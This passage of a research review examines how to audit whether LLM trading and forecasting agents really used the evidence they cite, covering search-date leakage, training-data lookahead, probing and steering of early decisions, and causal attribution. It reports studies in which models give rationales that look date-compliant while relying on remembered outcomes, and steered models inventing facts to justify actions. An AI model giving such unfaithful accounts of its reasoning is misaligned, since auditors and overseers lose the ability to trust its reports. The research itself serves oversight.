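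These were selected examples. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each from Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about the answer.

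About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. With Google, 71% of the questions had one or more pages containing a major clue, and 41% had a page that gave the answer away. With DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%. The grader's scores exactly matched human labels for 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page does not always help, since another page gave its last update as 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

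To see how much this could inflate results, El Lahib and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 of the questions using pages they supplied. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages that contained no later information and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. This difference probably overstates the effect in an ordinary backtest, because every one of the 93 questions had a page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the many harmless ones that a search would also return.

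Zhang and colleagues checked whether the rationales models wrote for their forecasts contained information from after the reference date. They used 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. They split each rationale into separate claims, checked when each had become public, and weighted each claim by its effect on the forecast. Claims from after the reference date made up 16.7% to 18.5% of the weighted total when the models used date-filtered search, and at most 0.6% when they had no search.

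Stricter filtering reduces leaks of later information but doesn't eliminate them. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that their date-limited news searches returned articles from after the cutoff, some of which effectively answered the question. They removed these later articles. *OracleProto* (2026) describes an automatic filter that discards search results containing later information. In a random sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the cutoff. At that rate, if leaks were independent, an agent that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one, though many leaks would have nothing to do with its question.

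### What the model remembers from training

An agent's decision can also draw on information the model learned in training. In live trading, this raises no timing problem because training came before the decision. In a test on past dates, though, the model may have learned the outcome in training, even if the agent cites only articles that were available before the decision.

One proposed remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model had seen theirs. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, earlier than any of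 the outcomes. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for a model to suppress.

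They also asked the models to reason step by step and checked the reasoning on the older questions for information from after the 2023 date. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their reasoning passed the check 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the other six. Yet the reasoning models had the larger remaining gap, with an average Brier score 0.097 better on the older questions than on the newer ones, compared with 0.067 for the others.

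Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning may teach models to write compliant reasoning that still leads to the answer they remember, but the experiment doesn't test this. It included only three reasoning models, the larger gap could mean that stronger models remember more, and the difference in how clean the reasoning looked was tiny. There is firmer evidence that nearly all the reasoning looked clean in both groups while the advantage persisted.

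Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions were probably not much harder. The comparison is imperfect because the humans made their forecasts soon after each question opened, while the models had to imagine themselves at the start of 2023, which is further from the newer events. A comparison of two models on the same questions from late 2024 avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September cutoff, scored 0.204. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have seen, so better general forecasting ability doesn't explain its lead.

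Sometimes the leak is visible in the answer. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications that it should not have known about. Other cases can't be judged from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, explaining that lasting ceasefires within a year are relatively rare. The forecast was right, but a forecaster who knew nothing of 2023 might have given the same number for the same reason.

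Zhang and colleagues check only the claims stated in a rationale. On questions whose answers the models could have learned in training, leaked claims made up only 1.0% to 5.2% of the weighted total when the models had no search tool and were instructed to respect the date. The true influence of later knowledge could be larger, because the method cannot count knowledge that affects an answer but does not appear in the rationale.

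Researchers can avoid lookahead bias by using only events from after the model's training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how well Llama 3.3 70B recalled what had happened to companies, and found that recall fell to about zero in the year after its December 2023 cutoff. A backtested trading agent's profits may also vanish after the cutoff. However, the period after a model's cutoff is often too short for a reliable test, and hiding company names in older data removes only some of the cues.

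Stated cutoffs are not fully reliable either. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues consider the model's release date a safer boundary, but a developer can still add newer facts to the instructions the model receives with every conversation.

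Another option is to train a model only on text from before a chosen year, as *DatedGPT* (2026) does. The version that stops at 2020 had steadily rising perplexity on text from after the cutoff, meaning it predicted that text less and less well, as one would expect if it had seen none of it. But training such models from scratch is expensive.

Even a model with no later knowledge can sometimes work out the answer from the test. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If a researcher reuses it in 2025 as a question with a known answer, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had this flaw.

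### Insider trading and the difference between having and using information

US courts have argued for decades about whether having information during a trade counts as using it. Federal law prohibits insiders from trading "on the basis of" important information that the public doesn't have. Jacobs and Dillon (2023), in *Use and Knowing Possession*, imagine an executive who has long planned to sell shares in her company to buy a house. A week before the sale, she learns of a major undisclosed accounting error at the company, and she sells anyway. She had inside information when she sold, but it may not have affected her decision.

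In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), a federal appeals court favoured a knowing-possession standard, under which prosecutors need not prove that the information caused the trade. The court reasoned that information, unlike "a loaded weapon which may stand ready but unused", cannot lie idle in the brain. It also thought that proving a trader had used the information would be too difficult.

Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, disagreed in *SEC v. Adler* (1998). Pegram, an insider at Comptronix, had sold 20,000 of its shares before the company announced bad news. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said the sale had saved him $17,625. Pegram said he was following an earlier plan to sell. The court held that a violation requires using the inside information, but that possessing it creates a strong inference of use, which the trader can try to rebut. Later that year, a third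 court also required use but rejected any such inference in criminal cases.

The SEC responded in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, which says a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. The SEC argued that a trader who is aware of inside information "inevitably makes use of" it, and that an awareness test would be clearer. Not all courts have accepted this. Jacobs and Dillon report that in 2016 the Eleventh Circuit still required proof of use and did not mention the rule.

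The rule does allow a defence for people who committed to a trade before they became aware of the information, for example by adopting a written plan. According to eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, the government's online text of the rule as of June 2026, the plan must set the amount, price and date, provide a formula for them, or prevent the person from influencing the trade later. The trade must also follow the plan. The defence could apply to the executive if she had fixed the terms of her sale in such a plan before she learned of the error, because the error could not then have influenced those terms.

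The rule treats a change to the amount, price or timing as a new plan, because the person has made a new decision. Directors and officers must also wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first trade, which makes it harder to profit from something they already knew. The executive in the example had only an intention to sell, so the defence would not protect her.

A trading agent's developer could produce similar evidence. Suppose the developer logged a rule at 13:00 to buy 200 shares if the price rose by 2%, and the program carried out the rule without consulting the model. Then the article that arrived at 14:02:41 played no part in the purchase, even if the agent later cites it.

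The SEC's shortcut of treating awareness as use is much less suitable for checking citations. Insiders have a motive to deny using information, and the shortcut keeps them from relying on a denial that is hard to disprove. An agent that cites an article, however, claims to have used it. If auditors treated availability as use, they would confirm that claim for any cited article in the agent's context, even one the agent hadn't used.

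An agent can use only evidence that was available to it, but it can have a lot of evidence and gain little from it. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with an average of 73.5 leak-free pages per question and 0.244 with none. Some pages may have improved individual forecasts while others made them worse, but an auditor who knew only that the pages were in the context could not tell which, if any, had changed a forecast.

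## When was the decision made?

The trading agent's log records when it ordered the shares, but not when it decided to buy them. The model wrote its chain of thought in the 28 seconds between receiving the article and placing the order. It may have decided in the first sentence of that reasoning, in the last, or even earlier, during call 6, before it had seen any news.

### Three senses of "decided"

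We can say an agent has decided in three senses. In the weakest, its action is predictable from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Its choice is settled if it would take the same action when made to answer immediately. Its choice is fixed if nothing the model later reads or writes could change it.

Suppose the trading agent has seen a 2.1% rise in the share price and is about to search for news. It nearly always buys after such a rise, so the purchase is predictable. If the program interrupted and required an order, the agent would buy, so its choice is settled. But the choice is not fixed, because the agent would not buy if the search returned a report of accounting fraud.

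A choice can also be predictable before it is made. A teacher can predict that a good pupil will answer 391 when asked for 17 × 23, even though the pupil would have to guess if forced to answer immediately.

Researchers cannot test everything that might follow a choice, so an experiment can show only that the choice stayed the same under the changes they made. It is easier to be sure a choice is settled when the model can no longer change it, as in the earlier example, where the buying rule logged at 13:00 fixed the agent's response to a price rise.

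### Making the model answer early

Researchers use forced answering to find out whether a model has settled on a choice. They cut the chain of thought partway through, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. They can repeat this after every sentence to find the point after which the answer no longer changes.

Restarting the model halfway and letting it continue normally doesn't show when it made its decision if the program always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that such a restart always reproduces the original ending, whether or not the model had settled on it by then.

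The researchers instead measured the probability of each possible answer at every token before the answer appeared. For yes-or-no questions, they used δ = log P(yes) − log P(no), which is 0 when both answers are equally likely and 2 when "yes" has a probability of 88%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and gave its verdict on the last of five lines. The researchers defined the commitment time as the first point at which the eventual answer had a probability of at least 88% and the other answer never again became more likely before the verdict. On average, this came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. The commitment time can only be identified in retrospect, because its definition depends on the probabilities at later tokens.

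Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three open models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had helped. Usually a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one. This sentence often came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. After that, the models often wrote that they were rechecking the answer, but the checks had little effect on it.

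Some of these settled answers could still change. When the researchers altered half the numbers in the reasoning after the settling point, gpt-oss-20b changed its answer in 28% of runs on a set of competition problems. It changed its answer in 73% of runs when they instead cut the reasoning off at that point and altered half the numbers before it.

A forced answer can also be a guess. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first step at which the forced answer is correct, but on a question with four options, a blind guess is correct a quarter of the time. Still, early answers often match the final ones. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a forecasting model to answer at once, it gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions.

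### How probes and steering work

A probe is a small classifier that reads information off a model's activations. At each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. To build a probe for tool calls, researchers:

1. run the model on many prompts and save the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the reasoning starts;
2. label each saved list *x* with what the model went on to do, using 1 for a tool call and 0 for none;
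3. fit a list of weights *w*, one for each number, so that *p* = σ(*w* · *x*) comes as close as possible to the labels;
4. test the probe on prompts that they left out of the fitting.

Here *w* · *x* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns that total into a probability. Suppose each list had only two numbers and the weights were 1 and −1. An activation of (3, 1) would give a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the probe would predict a tool call. An activation of (1, 2) would give a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe would predict no tool call.

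Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A probe cannot raise its AUROC by always predicting the more common outcome.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. A common method takes the average activation over cases with a tool call (μ₊) and subtracts the average over cases without one (μ₋). The result is the difference-of-means vector, *v* = μ₊ − μ₋. While the model runs, the researchers replace its activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. The size of α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from tool calls. If the averages in the two-number example are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then *v* is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, steering changes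 an activation of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), and the probe's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.62.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the action, but the model may not use that information. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe for errors in a model's reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.95, yet four attempts to correct the errors by intervening on that signal failed. Steering tests whether the direction *v* influences the action. If shifting the activations along *v* changes the action and an equally large shift in an unrelated direction does not, then *v* affects the choice.

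### Tool calls readable before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to ask whether reasoning models choose a tool call before they start to reason. They studied two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a question to the user or an admission that the tools can't help. BFCL mixes simple tool requests with requests that no available tool fits.

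Logistic probes applied just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. The probes did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but their scores were near-perfect by the end. The predictions from before the reasoning agreed with those from the end more than 80% of the time, and the end predictions almost always matched what the model did.

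Some of this early signal may reflect only the prompt. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and the BFCL requests come from two collections, one in which a tool fits and one in which none does. A probe could score well by detecting such features, even if the model had not yet chosen anything. The main analysis does not compare the probes with a classifier given only the prompt text. That comparison would show how much of the signal these features explain.

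The researchers then built a difference-of-means vector from the activations before the reasoning and added it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. They tested each direction on 100 requests where the model had originally taken the opposite action. The table shows how many of those actions flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
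|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers used a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true or false. It flipped no actions, so disturbance alone does not explain the flips.

The strongest steering induced tool calls on 62% of When2Call requests when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but on 29% when it answered directly. If the choice had been fixed before the reasoning began, reasoning should not have made the model easier to steer. The steering vector acted on every reasoning token, so part of its effect probably came through what the model wrote.

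The steered models often generated reasoning that supported the new action. In one example, a user said "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally responded that it could not play the song. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. When steered away from tool calls, the model wrote that the city might need a state, and asked for more details instead of searching.

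GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on a label for 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it had acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it. Under suppression, the main change in 18 of the 27 flips with an agreed label was longer and more hesitant deliberation.

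### Early answers to yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found early answers outside tool use as well, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (earlier titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*). They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether behaviour is acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and logical deduction. These were not reasoning models, but they were prompted to think step by step.

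Probes predicted the final answer before the first word of reasoning. They did so almost perfectly for anachronisms and social behaviour (AUROC of at least 0.988), and less well for sport (0.81 to 0.96) and logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88). Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

The anachronism task shows that a predictable, settled answer can still change. The models changed at most 14% of their answers when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, but 52% to 78% when the researchers edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer.

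For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering by the same amount in a random direction. The abstract of the earlier version gave a flip rate of over 50%, which the current abstract omits. One steered model supported its new answer with the false claim that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. Other models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. For example, one wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

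Many flips were less orderly than these. Cox and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind flipped answers, and drew a sample of 200 to check that model's consistency. The model had originally labelled 47 of these as confabulation, 40 as true premises with an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both false premises and an unsupported conclusion. Steering therefore often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

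The method also worked poorly on the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-20b. The probes scored above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought.

### Easy recall and hard questions

How early a reasoning model settles on an answer seems to depend on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to identify DeepSeek-R1's or gpt-oss-120b's answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, forced answers, and a monitor, which is a separate model that checks whether the reasoning text so far points to an answer.

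On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the monitor all started near chance and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from the monitor's by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

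One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90% throughout. Another question was about what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted Python 2. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, so the 90% reading did not match its final decision.

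Expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. When the probe's confidence stayed high throughout DeepSeek-R1's answer to one of the recall questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step as in its other answers to those questions.

The probe in these experiments combined activations from many tokens because probes that read a single token did little better than chance. The weakness of single-token probes might also explain part of the dip that Esakkiraja and colleagues found early in the reasoning. Their probes read one token at a time, so the model's inclination may have stayed the same while becoming harder to detect at that token.

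Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that a probe could predict an agent's decision reliably only late in its reasoning. The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. The method could detect an early decision, since the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt for a version of the model that the researchers had trained to answer without reasoning.

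The probe at the end may have detected the conclusion the model had just written, so the late jump could exaggerate how suddenly the decision formed. The timing test also used only 196 examples, and full conversations gave a modest early signal that the shorter extracts did not. A separate experiment supports the view that the reasoning mattered. The agent's decisions stayed slightly closer to the originals when the researchers kept the first half of the reasoning than when they used neutral filler.

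This result does not directly contradict *Therefore I am. I Think*, because the tasks differ. A prompt often makes it obvious whether any of the tools fits the request. Whether to interrupt a conversation is less clear. Even with reasoning, the Qwen3-8B agent stayed silent at 58% of the moments when it should have spoken. Mendi and Bent also controlled for what a classifier could learn from the prompt's text. Running both tasks with that control would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the method.

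### A choice that turns on one verb

When a model chooses before it reasons, something in the prompt may have caused the choice. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with pairs of coding requests that differed by one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs that produced this contrast. They turned off the model's reasoning, so its first token showed whether it had chosen a tool call.

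One study averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs of matching requests to get a tool-call vector, then tested it on 200 other pairs. Adding the vector at one layer, at the last position of the prompt, made the model call a tool for every request to discuss or analyse. Subtracting it stopped every call on the matching requests to write or build.

The same vector had a weaker but substantial effect in long telecom conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, where the model had 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model had originally replied in text. Random vectors of the same size suppressed 1.5% of calls and induced none. The researchers found similar vectors in six other models.

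They also found that the part of the prompt showing how to format a tool call gave the model a strong tendency to make one. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral request, but fell to 0.004 when the request used a verb such as "discuss". The model had chosen by its first token, but its choice still depended on the user's request.

### From an early decision to rationalization

Steering experiments show that models can invent reasons for actions that researchers push them into. Like the choice-blindness experiment with swapped photographs, they don't show what happens with genuine choices, since an ordinary model has no vector added to its activations. The steering can also be very strong. By Esakkiraja and colleagues' formula, a steering strength of α = 1 would already move the average activation for requests without a tool call to the average for requests with one. Their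 strongest settings were 12 and 30.

A steered model may describe its reasoning accurately. If steering made Qwen3-4B treat the volume control as a way to play music, its reasoning could have led to the tool call and explained it correctly. Cox and colleagues reply that in some of their cases the stated facts stayed true while the answer changed, so the reasoning cannot have produced the new answer. But they also added the vector while the model wrote its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the answer directly.

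Ignoring written reasoning can also be better. Cox and colleagues consider a model that has the right answer to a simple question but makes a mistake in its reasoning. If it overrides the mistake and gives the right answer, its reasoning is unfaithful, but most users would prefer that to a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues add that when computing time is limited, it makes sense for a confident model to write less and to discount reasoning that contradicts its early answer. But when the early answer is wrong, this leads the model to discount the reasoning that would have corrected it.

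Even an early decision may have come after the cited evidence. In the first log of the share purchase, the input to call 7 included the article. Even if the model chose to buy before it wrote any reasoning, it had already read the article, which may have driven the choice as the verb did in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The reasoning would then have come after the decision but still named its real cause. Evidence can also change a model's internal state without appearing in its reasoning. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model, a probe registered effects of removed articles that the reasoning left out.

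If the agent's choice was already fixed when it wrote its search request in call 6, the article that came back at 14:02:41 cannot have driven the purchase. If the choice was only settled, the article could still have changed it, for example by reporting poor earnings. An auditor could restart the agent many times from the saved input to call 6 and make it decide without searching. If it ordered 200 shares nearly every time, it would probably have bought them without the good news. If it usually declined to buy, the decision probably came later, and the article may have driven it.

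## What it means for evidence to drive a decision

An article can reach the agent before it decides to make a purchase, and favour that purchase, without affecting the decision. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people, who often have several good reasons for an action but act on only one of them.

### Having a reason and acting for it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why she did it. On his account, a reason explains an action only if the person "performed the action because he had the reason" (quoted in Speaks, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, 2004), and he argued that this "because" is causal.

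The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he also wants a cream soda, which he believes he can get at Gus's. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but in the example he goes only for the haircut. Davidson saw no way to explain the difference between the two desires except that only the desire for a haircut caused the trip.

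Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas nobody can intentionally signal a turn without intending to signal one. This argument confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun's rays and the burn are still separate. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making the causal view dominant.

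Philosophers who reject the causal view still need a way to tell Larry's two reasons apart. Some use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. These philosophers deny that such facts depend on causes. An auditor doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both sides would accept evidence about what Mary would have done if the asparagus had been unhealthy.

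Davidson's distinction was about beliefs and desires, but it also applies to an agent whose evidence is text in its context, even if we don't assume that language models have beliefs. An agent that cites an earnings article, but would have bought anyway because the price was rising, is like Larry citing the cream soda.

### Use as an intervention

An agent used a piece of evidence if its decisions with the evidence in the context differ from its decisions without it, all else held fixed. Because a model can decide differently each time it runs, the comparison is between two distributions, each giving how often the agent would make every possible decision. The agent used the evidence if, for at least one decision *d*,

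P(*D* = *d* | do(*E* = 1), *c*) ≠ P(*D* = *d* | do(*E* = 0), *c*)

- *D* is the decision, such as the number of shares ordered, and *d* is one possible value, such as 200.
- *E* is 1 if the evidence is in the context and 0 if it is not.
- do(...) means that an investigator sets *E*, whatever the agent would have found for itself.
- *c* is everything else up to the moment the evidence entered, including the instructions, the portfolio, earlier tool results, the model and its settings.
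- P is the probability of the decision under those conditions.

Suppose the trading agent orders 200 shares in 80 of 100 runs with the article and in 20 of 100 runs without it, and orders nothing in the rest. The article raises the probability of the order by 0.60. That difference is too large to be sampling noise, so the agent used the article.

The investigator has to set *E* because ordinary records can mislead. Suppose an agent searches for news only after the price has risen, and also tends to buy after a rise. It will then have bought more often when it had an article, even if it ignores every article it reads. Removing the article while leaving the price rise in place separates the article's effect from that of the price rise.

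The investigator holds fixed only what came before the article. If the article led the agent to run another search or reason differently, those later steps are part of how the article affected the decision, so the investigator has to let them change.

The definition describes what the agent tends to do, but the agent cites evidence to explain a single purchase. If the article never stops the agent from buying, about 20 of the 80 purchases made with it would have happened anyway, so there is about a 75% chance that any one of them depended on the article. If the article sometimes prompts purchases and sometimes prevents them, the distributions of decisions with and without it could match even though it changes individual decisions.

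### Why timing and relevance fall short

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates which news articles moved prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Traders there buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 0.69 means roughly a 69% chance. The researchers gave a language model, Qwen3.5-397B, each price change and a set of articles published before the new price, and the model scored how likely each article was to have driven the change.

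One contract was on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points in December 2025. Just before the price jumped from 0.690 to 0.844, a news outlet reported that the bank would consider the pros and cons of a rise. The model gave this article a score of 0.95. Yu and colleagues think it plausibly carried the news that moved the price.

Another contract was on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. The contract's price fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat, which offered traders no reason to sell. It often named the same article as the cause of moves in other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen. Yu and colleagues conclude that the score reflected a shared topic rather than a cause.

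Both articles were on topic and came before the price they were supposed to explain, so a check of timing and relevance would pass both. A stricter check would also require the article's news to be consistent with the direction of the move. That would catch the Ethereum error, but it would not prove the Bank of Japan explanation, because traders might have been reacting to something else that day.

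The study's prompt did include the counterfactual question, with instructions to give a low score if the price would have moved about as much without the article. But the model could only judge this from the text, since nobody can rerun the market without the article. Such judgements also vary between models. Qwen3.5-397B attributed 11.9% of price changes to news, while the smaller Qwen3-32B attributed 47.8%.

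Yu and colleagues also assume that a single event drives each price move and that the market does not produce the news. They accept that the second assumption is weaker for events the market generates. For example, Ethereum's price may start falling for other reasons, and a report that traders are selling may then appear before most of the fall. Unlike with a market, an investigator can often remove the article from an agent's input and check whether its decision changes.

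### Two articles reporting the same event

Removing one article can still mislead if another reports the same news. Suppose a forecasting agent gives an event a probability of 0.40 when it sees neither article A nor article B, and 0.70 when it sees either or both. The forecast is overdetermined because either article alone is enough to raise it. The table shows four calculations an investigator could make.

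| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the forecast need article A, given that B was there? | 0.70 − 0.70 | 0 |
| Did it need the news that both articles carried? | 0.70 − 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Would A have been enough without B? | 0.70 − 0.40 | 0.30 |
| What is A's share of the total effect? | ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 | 0.15 |

The last line is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint payoff among the players in a game. It averages an article's effect over every order in which the articles could arrive. A adds 0.30 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. B also averages 0.15, so the two shares add up to the full 0.30.

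An agent that cites only article A is right if it means that the news in A drove its forecast, but wrong if it means that the forecast depended on A itself. The first reading is more natural, and to check it the investigator should remove every item that carries the news. Removing the articles one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, leaving the forecast's rise from 0.40 to 0.70 unexplained.

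The Shapley value has the opposite weakness, because it can't show whether the agent could have done without an article. Suppose article A reports that a minister will back a bill if the budget passes, and article B reports that the budget has passed. The forecast stays at 0.40 with either article alone and rises to 0.70 with both. Removing either one lowers the forecast by 0.30, yet each has a Shapley value of only 0.15. An article's Shapley value also shrinks as more articles supply the same evidence. If ten articles were each enough to raise the forecast by 0.30, each would get 0.03.

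### What NESS and Halpern and Pearl add

Courts met the same problem with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which is enough to start a fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had happened, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

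The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in response to such flaws, according to *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics (2022)*. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. Article A alone is enough for a forecast of 0.70, and an empty set is not, so A is a cause, and B is a cause for the same reason.

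Halpern and Judea Pearl reach the same conclusion using a different method. They represent a situation as variables linked by equations. The lightning *L* and the match *M* each equal 1 if they occur and 0 if they don't. The fire equals max(*L*, *M*) when either is enough and min(*L*, *M*) when it takes both. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some permitted change to the other variables. When either is enough, the fire depends on the lightning once the match is set to 0, just as the forecast depends on A once B is removed.

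Their account also allows for degrees of responsibility. An event's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. When either article is enough, article A has a responsibility of 1/2, because B must be removed before the forecast depends on A. When the forecast needs both articles, A has a responsibility of 1. The measure therefore distinguishes these two cases, although the Shapley value is 0.15 in both. It does not measure the size of the effect, and in the first case it would still be 1/2 if the articles raised the forecast by only 0.01.

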